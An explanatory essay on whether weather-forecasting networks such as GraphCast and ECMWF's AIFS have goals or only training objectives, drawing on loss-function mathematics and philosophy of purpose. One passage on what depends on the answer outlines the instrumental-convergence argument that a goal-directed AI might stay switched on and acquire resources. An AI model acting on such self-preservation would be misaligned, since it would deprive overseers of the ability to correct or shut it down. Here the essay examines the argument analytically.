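# Whether weather-forecasting networks and other narrow predictive models have goals or only objectives

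## What goals, objectives and loss functions are

A weather network is a computer program trained on decades of past weather records to forecast the weather. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network over many thousands of steps until it can turn a description of the present atmosphere into a close description of the atmosphere some hours later. Conventional forecasting programs instead solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a weather network, the AIFS, in its daily operations since February 2025. Weather networks are narrow predictive models because engineers train each one to predict a single kind of thing.

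Engineers often say that a weather network "tries" to minimise its error, and their publications use similar language. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Google DeepMind's weather network, says that one training choice "encourages it to express its uncertainty". *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) says that such networks smooth their forecasts "to avoid the double-penalty" for putting a storm in the wrong place. *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*, from Britain's Met Office, describes a network as "effectively rewarded" for a safe average. Taken literally, these phrases describe something that wants good scores, but they can also be read as shorthand for arithmetic that people performed on the network before they put it to use.

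The literal reading has had critics for years. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) objects to phrases such as "the model wants" because a network "has no needs or wants". In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) accepts this objection for calculators and compilers, whose goals belong to their operators, but finds talk of goals increasingly useful for predicting what AI systems will do when they book flights or carry out long projects. A weather network is much more complicated than a calculator but does much less than a booking system, so neither part of his view settles whether it has goals.

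### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed operation and passes the new numbers to the next layer. The last layer produces the output. For the AIFS, the input describes the temperature, wind, humidity and other properties of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago, and the output describes the atmosphere six hours from now. To forecast ten days ahead, ECMWF repeatedly feeds the output back in as input, a process called a rollout.

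Before training, the weights are close to arbitrary and the output is useless. To improve it, engineers need a number for how bad the output is. The loss function is the formula that supplies this number. The AIFS uses a weighted mean squared error, which in simplified form is

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ (fᵢ(x; w) − yᵢ)²

Here x is the input, w is the set of all the network's weights, fᵢ(x; w) is the forecast of quantity i, yᵢ is its value in the weather record, N is the number of quantities, and cᵢ is the importance the engineers assigned to quantity i. Because the formula squares each error, an error of four degrees adds sixteen times as much to the loss as an error of one degree.

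Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For every weight, the training program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The symbol ∇L(w) stands for the list of slopes, and η for the size of the step. For example, suppose a model with one weight, w, forecasts tomorrow's temperature as w times today's, and w starts at 1. Today is 10 degrees and tomorrow turns out to be 12, so the forecast of 10 has a squared error of 4. The slope is 2 × (10 − 12) × 10, or −40, so raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.001, w becomes 1.04, the forecast becomes 10.4, and the squared error falls to 2.56. Moldovan and colleagues ran 260,000 steps like this, on a vastly larger scale, with weather records from 1979 to 2022. They then ran about 7,900 steps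 on rollouts of up to three days. The training took roughly three days in total on a supercomputer.

A separate program computes the loss and updates the weights, and the network never receives its loss as an input. When training ends, the engineers freeze the weights, and the loss normally plays no further part in what the network does. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes GraphCast's loss as a comparison between a predicted state and a "verification state", meaning the weather that actually followed. The loss can't be computed during forecasting because that weather hasn't happened yet. Forecasters work out the error some days later, but they use it to judge the network, not to change its weights. The exceptions are systems that engineers design to keep learning during use.

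Training a weather network is a form of supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) illustrate the method with a spam filter that learns from e-mails people have marked as spam or not spam. For a weather network, the correct output is the recorded weather that followed, so nobody has to label it by hand.

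In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system acts, receives rewards, and learns which actions raise its total reward over time. The Commission's example is a robot arm that learns to grasp objects by trial and error. The reward indicates how good the chosen action was, but not which action would have been best. Each action also affects the situation the system faces next, so an action that brings no reward now can lead to reward later.

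The technical vocabulary of reinforcement learning includes words that imply purpose. Practitioners call the learner an "agent", which elsewhere means a system that pursues goals through its outputs. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the field's standard mathematics represents the agent's goal by its reward function. That is a choice about how to model a task, and it guarantees nothing about the system that training produces. Levine warns that agents trained to maximise a reward often do not seek that reward once in use, especially when conditions differ from those in training. Even in reinforcement learning, therefore, the inference from "people trained it to maximise X" to "it pursues X" needs an argument, although the vocabulary makes it look automatic.

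### Four uses of "objective" and "goal"

Much of the confusion comes from using two words for four things, and a single forecast can show the differences between them. Moldovan and colleagues compared 24-hour rainfall forecasts from two versions of the AIFS, both starting from the state of the atmosphere at midnight UTC on 1 June 2023. The older version produced patches of negative rainfall, which is impossible, and far too much drizzle. The revised version largely corrected both faults.

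The first candidate for the network's "objective" is its training loss. In the revised AIFS, total rainfall has a weight of 0.025 in the loss, against 6 for temperature in the upper air. The engineers chose most of these weights by experiment, so that the main variables would contribute about equally. Squared error does not depend on whether a forecast is physically possible, so on a dry day it penalises a forecast of minus one millimetre of rain as much as a forecast of plus one. The loss shaped the network during training, but the network did not use it to make the forecast for June 2023. No training step scored that forecast either, because the training records stopped at the end of 2022.

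The loss function still matters. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI weather prediction, ranks it as the most consequential design choice, but people make that choice. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes GraphCast as assigning "high importance" to surface temperature during training, although engineers gave surface temperature its large weight in the formula. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) notes that in every branch of machine learning a person specifies the objective before learning begins, and builds a theory of legal responsibility on that fact. Hilbert reserves "intention" for the human act of choosing and uses "goal" for whatever the function encodes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly treats loss functions as a way of specifying "the goals of artificial neural networks".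 This usage gives every trained network a goal by definition, even the one-weight thermometer model above, and so leaves no question about which networks have goals. "Objective" is therefore the better name for what a training process is set up to minimise or maximise.

The designers' goals are separate from the loss function. ECMWF wants forecasts that people can use, and its engineers added sunlight at the ground and wind at 100 metres to the AIFS because these matter for renewable energy. They also stopped the network from predicting negative rainfall by adding a final layer that turns negative values into zero, without changing the loss function. The versions with and without this layer had the same purpose and the same form of loss but behaved differently.

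A loss can also fail to serve its designer's purpose in ways that are harder to spot. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) considers an engineer who wants a system to give good advice based on chest X-rays. An obvious approach, penalizing mistakes more heavily when they matter more to patients, can make the advice worse. This is because the loss affects both what the system learns from the images and how it classifies them afterwards, and a loss that suits one of these tasks can impair the other.

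The trained network also has a function. The function of a part or system is what it was selected, trained or designed to do. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a doctor can say that it does this badly without implying that the heart wants blood to circulate. The function of the AIFS is to turn descriptions of the recent atmosphere into a description of the atmosphere six hours later, and a forecast of negative rainfall is a malfunction in the same sense as a leaking heart valve. A system's function is different from a user's current purpose. An electricity trader who uses the June forecast to bet on solar output has a new purpose for it, but the network's function stays the same.

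The remaining sense of "goal", which makes the question interesting, is an outcome that the system itself pursues, so that its outputs can be explained by their tendency to bring that outcome about. The AIFS had a goal in this sense in June 2023 only if it forecast the drizzle because doing so tended to bring something about, such as a low error score. Past training on error scores left the network disposed to forecast drizzle, but that is not enough, because habits form in a similar way.

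Abel and Ho describe an experiment that psychologists use to distinguish goals from habits. A rat learns to run to water at one spot in a maze, and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, they take this as evidence that it had the goal of reaching water. If it keeps going there, they treat the running as a habit. Abel and Ho hold that a goal is distinctive because it combines with new knowledge to produce new behaviour.

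*Subjective functions* (2025) also distinguishes objectives that come from outside an agent from those that arise within it and are defined by its own features. The AIFS's loss is external. Training on an external objective might still instil a goal, so the loss proves neither that the network has a goal nor that it lacks one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise separate the criterion used to train an AI system, the instruction given in use, and the objective that best describes the resulting behaviour, and they hold that evidence for one is not evidence for another.

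The law does not settle the question either. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to work out from its input how to produce predictions or other outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission's non-binding guidelines describe explicit objectives as goals that a developer encodes directly, for instance as a cost function to optimise, and implicit objectives as those that an observer may deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. The Commission distinguishes both from the "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends.

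So the legal term covers the training loss and partly covers outcomes that a system pursues, with no test for telling them apart. The definition determines which products the Act covers, and a spam filter qualifies. The Commission excludes a machine-learned component that speeds up the cloud calculations inside a physics-based weather model because it does no more than "basic data processing", a reason that doesn't involve goals.

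### What depends on the answer

Many arguments about dangerous AI start by assuming a system that has a goal. Whatever the goal is, staying switched on and acquiring resources will often help to achieve it, so a capable system may come to do these things without being asked. Behaviour is instrumental in this sense when a system produces an output because of what that output makes possible later. Sienicki and Sienicki restrict the argument to systems whose behaviour can usefully be modelled as directed at an objective, and they ask anyone who makes it to identify the criterion the system uses to select its actions.

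If a weather network pursued low error, the argument would apply to it in principle, and one could ask whether it would favour forecasts that made the weather, or people's responses to it, easier to predict. If low error is only the objective of its training, the argument does not apply, because it starts from a goal. The network could still do harm, since a missed storm can kill people. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves list misuse, unreliable execution and organisational failure as dangers that require no goal in the machine.

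Whether a network has goals also bears, though more remotely, on its moral status. According to desire theories of welfare, a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it wants. On this view, a network with no desires would have no interests to respect, however much it resembled a brain in other ways, but a network with goals of its own might.

Philosophers and engineers disagree about what it takes to pursue an outcome. One criterion is feedback control, where a system has a goal if it detects departures from some state and acts to reduce them, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Another, suggested by Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, is that a system has goals if ascribing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour well. On the philosopher Patrick Butlin's account, it matters whether training favoured outputs for their later effects. Some researchers score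 how closely a system's outputs fit the pursuit of a candidate goal. Others look inside the network for a representation of an outcome that steers the outputs towards that outcome.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds difficulties with both the behavioural and the internal approach. It concludes that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure" and only indicates how well some formal model fits the system. If so, whether the AIFS has a goal depends partly on which model of it we have reason to use.

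## GraphCast and what its training objective explains

GraphCast is a good case for finding out how much a training objective explains, because Google DeepMind published its loss function, code and trained weights, and other researchers have since changed the loss and recorded how the forecasts changed. The network is also simple by current standards. It has 36.7 million weights, which Lam and colleagues describe as relatively small for modern machine learning, and it produces a single forecast without estimating how likely it is.

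### How GraphCast makes a forecast

Like the AIFS, GraphCast starts from a snapshot of the present atmosphere and another from six hours earlier. Each snapshot covers about a million grid points, roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has 227 values: six quantities, such as temperature and humidity, at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere, plus five at the surface. In early experiments, two snapshots gave better forecasts than one, and a third helped too little to justify the extra computer memory. The network also receives information that is known in advance, including the time of day, the season and the position of land and sea.

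The first layers convert the snapshots into numbers attached to 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. The next sixteen layers combine each point's numbers with those of the points linked to it. Some links join neighbours and others span thousands of kilometres, so conditions over the Pacific can affect the numbers for Europe within a few layers. The last layers convert the result back to the original grid as the predicted change in each quantity over the next six hours. Adding these changes to the present snapshot produces the forecast.

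GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in forty successive steps, which take under a minute on one specialised chip. ECMWF's physics-based program takes about an hour on a cluster of 11,664 processor cores, although it works at a finer resolution. GraphCast is not designed to generate alternative forecasts and compare their likely errors, although its layers could in principle have learned to do something equivalent.

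Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017 and kept later years for testing. The data came from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which uses a physics-based program to fill the gaps between historical observations. Training took about 311,000 steps over four weeks on 32 chips. The training loss measured the error of a single six-hour forecast until the last 11,000 steps, when it measured the error over rollouts of up to three days.

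The loss is a weighted squared error like that of the AIFS, written here with three separate weighting factors:

L = mean of Σⱼ sⱼ wⱼ aᵢ (x̂ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

Here x̂ᵢⱼ is the forecast of quantity j at grid point i, and xᵢⱼ is the value in ERA5. The mean runs over grid points, forecast times and starting dates. The factor aᵢ is the area that the grid point represents, which shrinks towards the poles. The factor sⱼ puts different quantities on a common scale, so an error of a given size is penalized more in a quantity that normally changes little in six hours. The factor wⱼ is the weight the engineers gave each quantity. For the upper air they made it proportional to air pressure, so the thin air of the stratosphere counts for little. Everything at or above the height where pressure falls to 50 hectopascals (hPa), about a twentieth of its value at sea level, contributes 0.66% of the total weight.

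Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast, on 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and forecast time. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them, and most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, where its training loss gives errors low weight. The share on which GraphCast was significantly better rose to 96.9% when the 50 hPa level was left out, and to 99.7% when the 100 hPa level was left out as well. This pattern is what we would expect if the loss determined where the network became accurate, but it doesn't prove that the low weights caused the weakness, because the stratosphere also differs physically from the air below.

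### The leading weather networks in late 2026

GraphCast is no longer the most accurate weather network. Google's WeatherNext 3 now leads in probabilistic forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, according to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026). It issues a forecast every hour, using recent satellite images and ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere's state. Each forecast is an ensemble of 64 alternative forecasts that run for 15 days. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) lists Search, Gemini and Maps among the products that use it.

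*WeatherNext 3* credits a related network, WeatherNext-Cyclones, with the best operational predictions of tropical cyclones in the 2025 hurricane season. Google DeepMind released that model openly in August 2026, and its *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model gives up to an extra day of warning.

ECMWF runs two versions of the AIFS, one for single forecasts and one, AIFS ENS, for ensembles. It is also testing networks for other tasks. On 4 December, *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Another experimental system, AI-DOP, works directly from observations, without the physics-based estimate of the present atmosphere that most networks rely on. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) describes the work to run it in real time.

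GraphCast and the first AIFS were trained to minimize squared error, while WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS were trained on scores designed for ensembles. The change was largely a response to a fault in the older networks' forecasts that follows mathematically from minimizing squared error.

### Why squared error produces blurred storms

Suppose a storm will lower the air pressure by 40 hPa at either place A or place B, and nothing in the present weather indicates which. A forecaster who predicts A is right half the time, with no error. The other half of the time, the storm hits B and the forecast is off by 40 hPa at both places, for a total squared error of 40² + 40², or 3,200. The expected squared error is therefore 1,600.

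Now suppose the forecaster predicts a drop of 20 at both places. Wherever the storm goes, the forecast is wrong by 20 at each place, so the total squared error is 20² + 20², or 800. This is half the expected error of committing to one place, and no other pair of numbers has a lower expected error. Yet the forecast describes two weak storms, which will certainly not occur. Forecasting no storm gives an error of 1,600, the same as the expected error of committing to one place. A forecast with a storm of the right strength therefore has a lower expected error than a forecast of no storm only if it has a better than even chance of putting the storm in the right place.

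Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts once where it is missing and again where it should not be. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a general version of the argument. Let ρ be the correlation between forecast and weather, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match, and let σ be the strength of the forecast's variations relative to the real ones. The expected squared error is then

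σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is lowest when σ equals ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, a forecast with variations of realistic strength has an error of 0.80, and one with variations of 0.6 times that strength has an error of 0.64. The less predictable a feature is, the more a network must weaken it to reach the lowest error. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, especially many days ahead, so they fade most.

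Subich and colleagues saw this while training a coarser version of GraphCast. For temperature patterns about 400 kilometres across, the strength of the forecast variations closely followed their correlation with the real weather. The forecasts became smooth early in training, then regained some of their sharpness as the network learned to predict these patterns. The effect is still large enough to matter in the finished GraphCast, which forecast Storm Eunice as too weak and too smooth three and a half days before it struck north-western Europe in February 2022.

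A network can beat a physics-based forecast on squared error partly by blurring its predictions, which also complicates claims about skill. To check this, Lam and colleagues fitted smoothing filters to both GraphCast and HRES, using the amount of blur that minimized each one's error. GraphCast still had lower error on 88.0% of the comparisons, so blurring does not explain most of its advantage.

### Scores for ensembles

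An ensemble can represent the uncertain storm without weakening it, by putting a full-strength storm at A in half its members and at B in the other half. To train a network to do this, engineers need a loss that compares a whole set of forecasts with the single outcome that occurred. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are two forecasts drawn independently from the ensemble, and E is the average over such draws. The score is the ensemble's average distance from y minus half the average distance between its members, and lower scores are better.

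At place A, half the members of the storm ensemble predict a drop of 40 and half predict none. Whichever turns out to be true, the members' average distance from the truth is 20. Two members drawn at random differ by 40 half the time, so the average distance between members is also 20. CRPS subtracts half of that from the average distance from the truth, which gives a score of 10. The calculation for place B is the same. If every member instead contains the blurred forecast of 20, the distance from the truth is still 20 but the members do not differ, so the score is 20, which is twice as bad.

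For a single quantity, CRPS is lowest on average only when the ensemble's probabilities match the real ones. Disagreement among members therefore does not improve the score by itself, even though the spread is subtracted. If the storm were certain to strike A, a half-and-half ensemble would still score 10 there, while one with 40 in every member would score 0.

*FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) points out that this guarantee fails when engineers add up scores from many places. Suppose each ensemble member's forecasts for A and B are independent, as if set by two coin tosses. A quarter of the members will then contain two storms and another quarter none, although exactly one storm is coming. Each place still has the right probabilities, so the score is still 10 per place. An ensemble can therefore achieve the best available score even though it contains impossible weather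 maps.

### What happened when researchers changed the loss

The experiment by Subich and colleagues is the cleanest test of the loss's effect, because they changed little else. They took the released parameters of a version of GraphCast and continued training on the data its makers had used for fine-tuning. They kept the relative weights of the different quantities in the loss and most other settings, but replaced the squared error.

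Their new loss treats a weather map as a sum of patterns of different sizes, much as a sound is a sum of tones. For patterns of size k, let P be the strength of the forecast pattern (technically its power) and Q that of the real one. Let C, the coherence, measure how well the two line up, with 1 for a perfect match. Squared error can then be rewritten as

Σₖ (√P − √Q)² + 2√(PQ) (1 − C)

The term containing 1 − C penalizes misplaced patterns. Because 1 − C is multiplied by √(PQ), a network can reduce this penalty by making its own patterns fainter. Subich and colleagues replaced √(PQ) with whichever of P and Q is larger. With this change, forecasting a storm as weaker than it really is no longer reduces the penalty for misplacing it, and still increases the penalty for getting its strength wrong.

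If the coherence of a missing pattern counts as zero, the new formula reverses the ranking of the two forecasts for the two-place storm. With only two places, a map has two patterns: the average of A and B, and the difference between them. A forecast that commits to one place still has an expected loss of 1,600. The blurred forecast has the right average but no difference between the places, and its loss rises from 800 to 2,400.

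The extra training improved GraphCast's effective resolution, roughly the size of the smallest features that appear at realistic strength, from 1,250 kilometres to 160 kilometres. Its forecasts of the strength of tropical cyclones and of extreme surface winds also improved, and its map of Storm Eunice came closer to the real storm. The extra training took about 26 days on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year for training similar networks from scratch. The network still made one forecast at a time, although many researchers had assumed that sharp forecasts required an ensemble.

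Britain's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute tried a version of the same loss on their own network. In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) also added a penalty for errors in how sharply quantities change from place to place, which was meant to suppress unphysical artefacts. Either change alone could slightly worsen the ordinary error score, but together they produced much more realistic small-scale structure, with an error very similar to that of a network trained on squared error alone.

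Training with CRPS also changes what networks do. ECMWF and the Norwegian Meteorological Institute used it to train HourGlass, which fills in the hours between forecasts issued six hours apart. With squared error, the maps would have become blurriest midway between two forecasts, where uncertainty is greatest, and sharp again every sixth hour. Clare, Gahlen and colleagues (2026) report in *HourGlass* that CRPS training preserved realistic detail throughout. However, rain patterns persisted for several hours and then changed abruptly when the next six-hour period began. The researchers added loss terms for hourly changes and for the highest, lowest and average values over the period, and the jumps became less abrupt. HourGlass still underestimates the heaviest rain.

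In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev and colleagues dealt with the problem of impossible ensembles by adding a loss term that compares patterns of each size across the whole globe. Their forecasts kept a realistic mix of large and small features for up to 60 days. They attribute this partly to the network's architecture, which they consider "equally important", so the result is weaker evidence about the loss alone than the GraphCast experiment. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which describes the method behind WeatherNext 2 and 3, reports a better CRPS than GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind network, on 99.9% of targets, by an average of 6.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either, because the two networks differ in other ways too.

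GenCast also shows that squared error does not always cause blurring, because the effect depends on the task being scored. GenCast starts each forecast from random noise and removes the noise in stages, and its training used squared error to score the noise removal. Its individual forecasts are still sharp, because different starting noise leads to different storms.

The training data matter too. Part of WeatherNext 3 was trained on readings from weather stations, and its forecasts at first had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The loss had penalised errors only where there was a station. Adding artificial readings, taken from existing estimates of the weather, at 2,000 random locations for every hour of data greatly reduced the biases.

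### From a disposition to a goal

These experiments support the claim that GraphCast blurs uncertain storms because its training lowered squared error. When researchers changed the loss, the blurring largely disappeared. Someone who knew only the loss and how predictable the weather is could have worked out in advance that the forecasts would be smooth, and roughly which features would fade. In this sense, the objective explains the network's dispositions.

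The word "hedging" fits GraphCast's output, which lies between two possible storms, but it doesn't explain how GraphCast produced that output. A person who hedges a bet has two outcomes in mind and chooses a middle course to limit the loss. A table of the average pressure drop in past situations of this kind would also give 20 for both places, yet it has no motive for avoiding large errors. The same is true of a smoothing filter applied to a collection of physics-based forecasts, and Lam and colleagues' filter for HRES lowered the error of HRES forecasts by blurring them in this way.

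The loss-change experiments don't help to decide whether GraphCast is different. It would blur uncertain storms if it pursued low squared error, but also if it had only learned to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. Retraining on another loss might give it another goal in the first case and would change the learned mapping in the second, but both accounts predict the same maps after retraining.

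A defender of goals can reply that pursuing low error simply means producing it reliably over a wide range of conditions, and that demanding something more behind the behaviour is a prejudice in favour of human minds. The weather networks support this view. Subich and colleagues note that networks with very different architectures, including one that uses no grid, also produce smooth forecasts. Saying that these networks minimise squared error identifies what they have in common, which a description of GraphCast's layers would leave out, and lets us predict how the next such network will behave.

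But the networks also share a training procedure, and that is enough to explain the resemblance. Reliability alone is also a very low standard. A printed tide table gives accurate times of high water all year, in every kind of weather, and few people would say that it pursues accuracy. The version of FastNet trained on the combined loss has almost the same squared error as the version trained on squared error alone. If reliable results are enough for having a goal, both versions pursue low squared error to nearly the same degree, although engineers trained one of them on a different loss. A defender who says that only one version has this goal must appeal to its training as well as its reliability.

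The defender can consistently accept these consequences and say that tide tables have goals, but the question then loses most of its importance. Nobody expects a tide table to resist being thrown away in order to stay accurate. If "pursuing low error" describes a tide table, the phrase alone gives no reason to worry about what GraphCast might do to keep its errors low.

A stricter version of the view would require the system to keep its error low when its old habits stop working, much as a goal-directed rat still finds the water after experimenters move it in the maze. A fairer test of GraphCast would therefore change the weather and keep the score the same. Showing that its forecasts stay blurred when scored with CRPS would be unfair, since a system that pursues low squared error has no reason to improve on another score. Lam and colleagues came close to the fairer test when they trained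 versions of GraphCast on records ending in different years and tested them all on the weather of 2021. The version trained on records through 2017 was still competitive with HRES, but versions with more recent records did better, perhaps because they had captured recent climate trends. The older version did not improve on its own, and engineers had to retrain it to close the gap.

This counts against pursuit in the demanding sense, though not conclusively. A sailor with an outdated chart may miss the harbour while trying to reach it, but the sailor can notice an unexpected coastline and change course. GraphCast has no way to detect that an earlier forecast was wrong, because it receives a new description of the atmosphere for each forecast but never receives its earlier forecasts alongside it.

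## The thermostat, feedback and the intentional stance

On one account of goals, GraphCast has none because it cannot detect its own mistakes. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that a machine is purposeful when the gap between its present state and some final state controls what it does. Their essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, and it grew out of work on a forecasting device. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a machine to predict, from tracking data, where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as narrowing the gap between how things are and how they are meant to be.

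### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth and colleagues studied machines and animals from the outside, comparing their inputs with their outputs. They held that only some machines are purposeful. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but its hands move towards no particular final state. A target-seeking torpedo is different, because signals from the target keep changing its course. This is control by negative feedback, in which information about the remaining error restrains movements that would overshoot the goal.

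Later philosophers, notably Ernest Nagel, described goals through two features of behaviour, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, to stay on course. Neither feature requires a mind. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) uses the same two features and holds that goal-directedness "requires no intentionality". *Field goals* (2022) applies the idea to a sunflower whose head follows the sun.

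A thermostat has both features. Suppose someone sets it to 20°C when it is 5°C outside. At 20°C the house loses 3 degrees an hour and the boiler can add 12, so the thermostat keeps the boiler on for a quarter of the time. If someone opens a window and doubles the heat loss, the boiler runs for half the time and the house stays near 20°C. The thermostat fails only when the loss exceeds 12 degrees an hour.

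If a timer replaced the thermostat and ran the boiler for fifteen minutes in every hour, the house would be just as warm on the original day. But the timer would do nothing to maintain that temperature. When the window opened, it would keep running the boiler on the same schedule, and the temperature would fall to 12.5°C.

A weather network in use resembles the timer. If an engineer had found the fifteen-minute setting by reading a thermometer every evening and adjusting the timer until the house was comfortable, the engineer and the timer together would have corrected errors. Once the engineer left, the timer would only repeat the result. Training corrects errors in much the same way, so on the feedback account the training process pursues low error while it runs, but the frozen network does not have that goal.

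A rollout returns the network's output as its next input, but this is feedback only in a broader sense that Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished from the error-correcting kind. Engineers also use the word for any arrangement that returns part of a machine's output to its input, as in some electrical amplifiers, whether or not it corrects anything. During a ten-day rollout, GraphCast receives no observations of the actual weather, so an error in the first step passes into the second and often grows. Even with such observations, the network could not change the weather.

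Prediction can still be part of a goal-directed system. Rosenblueth and colleagues give the example of a cat that runs towards the place where a mouse is about to be. The cat uses its prediction to chase the mouse and keeps correcting its course by what it sees. A weather network is like the anti-aircraft predictor without the gun. If engineers connected it to a heating system that used tomorrow's forecast to keep a building at 20°C, the whole system would have a goal, but it would be a warm building, not an accurate forecast.

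So the thermostat passes the test and GraphCast fails it, because the test concerns how a system maintains a result, not how difficult the result is to produce. This leaves open whether the test is a good one.

### Marbles, cats and missing mice

The feedback account may count too many systems as goal-directed. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that a marble in a bowl is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any starting point on the side, and persistent, because it returns after a push. Yet nobody thinks it is trying to get there. A pendulum coming to rest raises the same problem. If every system that settles into equilibrium has a goal, the word is too broad to be useful.

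Nagel replied that several independent variables must govern a goal-directed system, which rules out the simplest cases. But Bedau describes a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length varies with temperature. Gravity and temperature are independent, yet the pendulum has no goal. Requiring two independent restoring forces does not help, because a magnet under a steel pendulum provides the second. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep the water content of blood steady, because they respond to the blood separately.

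Nagel later proposed that the correction must come from the way a system is put together and not from the laws of nature alone. For example, a governor slows a steam engine that runs too fast, but only while it is connected to the engine. Bedau answers that the marble's return also depends on how its system is put together, since the marble would no longer return if the bowl lost its sides. He thinks the approach fails because it tries to define goals without mentioning anything good or bad.

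The 1943 essay does better than Nagel's conditions because Rosenblueth and colleagues restricted purpose to "active" behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy for its own response. A marble rolls back on energy from the push, while a boiler burns fuel when the thermostat switches it on. The restriction rules out the marble and Bedau's pendulums, but not a candle flame, which burns its own fuel and recovers its height after a draught.

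None of this suggests that the weather network has goals. If the feedback test is too easy, failing it is even stronger evidence that the network has none. The objection that the test is too strict, because it overlooks goals that a system never reaches, could support the case that the network has goals. Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole but no mouse comes out. The cat's behaviour shows no successful correction, and the crouch alone doesn't reveal whether the cat is after a mouse or a bird.

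The usual reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby argues that the obvious ways of making this conditional precise either face counterexamples or become empty, and considers treating goal-directedness as a basic power of certain systems that cannot be reduced to such conditionals.

Asking what a system would do in other conditions is a useful test for goals only if those conditions change its surroundings and leave the system as it is. A thermostat in a house without fuel passes this test, because it would warm the house if someone filled the tank. GraphCast, with its weights fixed, does not start correcting its errors in any surroundings. It would reduce its errors if engineers resumed its training, but it would learn to make them larger if the engineers reversed the sign of the loss. If retraining counted, GraphCast would therefore have both goals.

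A system's behaviour can also leave its goal unclear, even when the system succeeds. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses plankton that move up and down in the water each day. They respond mainly to light, but the behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit that correlates with light levels, such as avoiding predators. A thermostat has the same ambiguity. If someone puts a lamp beside it, the sensor warms up, the boiler stays off and the room gets cold. The device corrects the temperature of its sensor, although its function is to control the temperature of the room.

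Okasha concludes that a process's actual behaviour heavily underdetermines its goal, and doubts that goal-directed processes form a natural kind. The supposed examples include a salmon's journey home, a tadpole's growth into a frog and the running of an engine, and we learn nothing about how the others work by explaining one. We may group them together only because they all remind us of someone trying to do something. Okasha prefers to save the idea of goal-directedness by looking inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour.

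### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three ways a person can predict the moves of a chess computer. From the physical stance, the person works out what the computer's parts will do from their condition and the laws of nature, which is practical mainly for breakdowns, such as an unplugged machine. From the design stance, the person assumes that the computer will work as designed and predicts its moves from its program. The best chess computers were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent had to use the intentional stance, treating the computer as a rational player that has information about the board and wants to win, and working out its best move.

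Dennett later made the stronger claim, in *True Believers* (1981), that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires. To apply the strategy, we work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and experience, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get it.

The intentional stance has to give us predictive power that we did not have before, or it would work on everything. Dennett illustrates this with the lectern in a lecture hall. If we suppose that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

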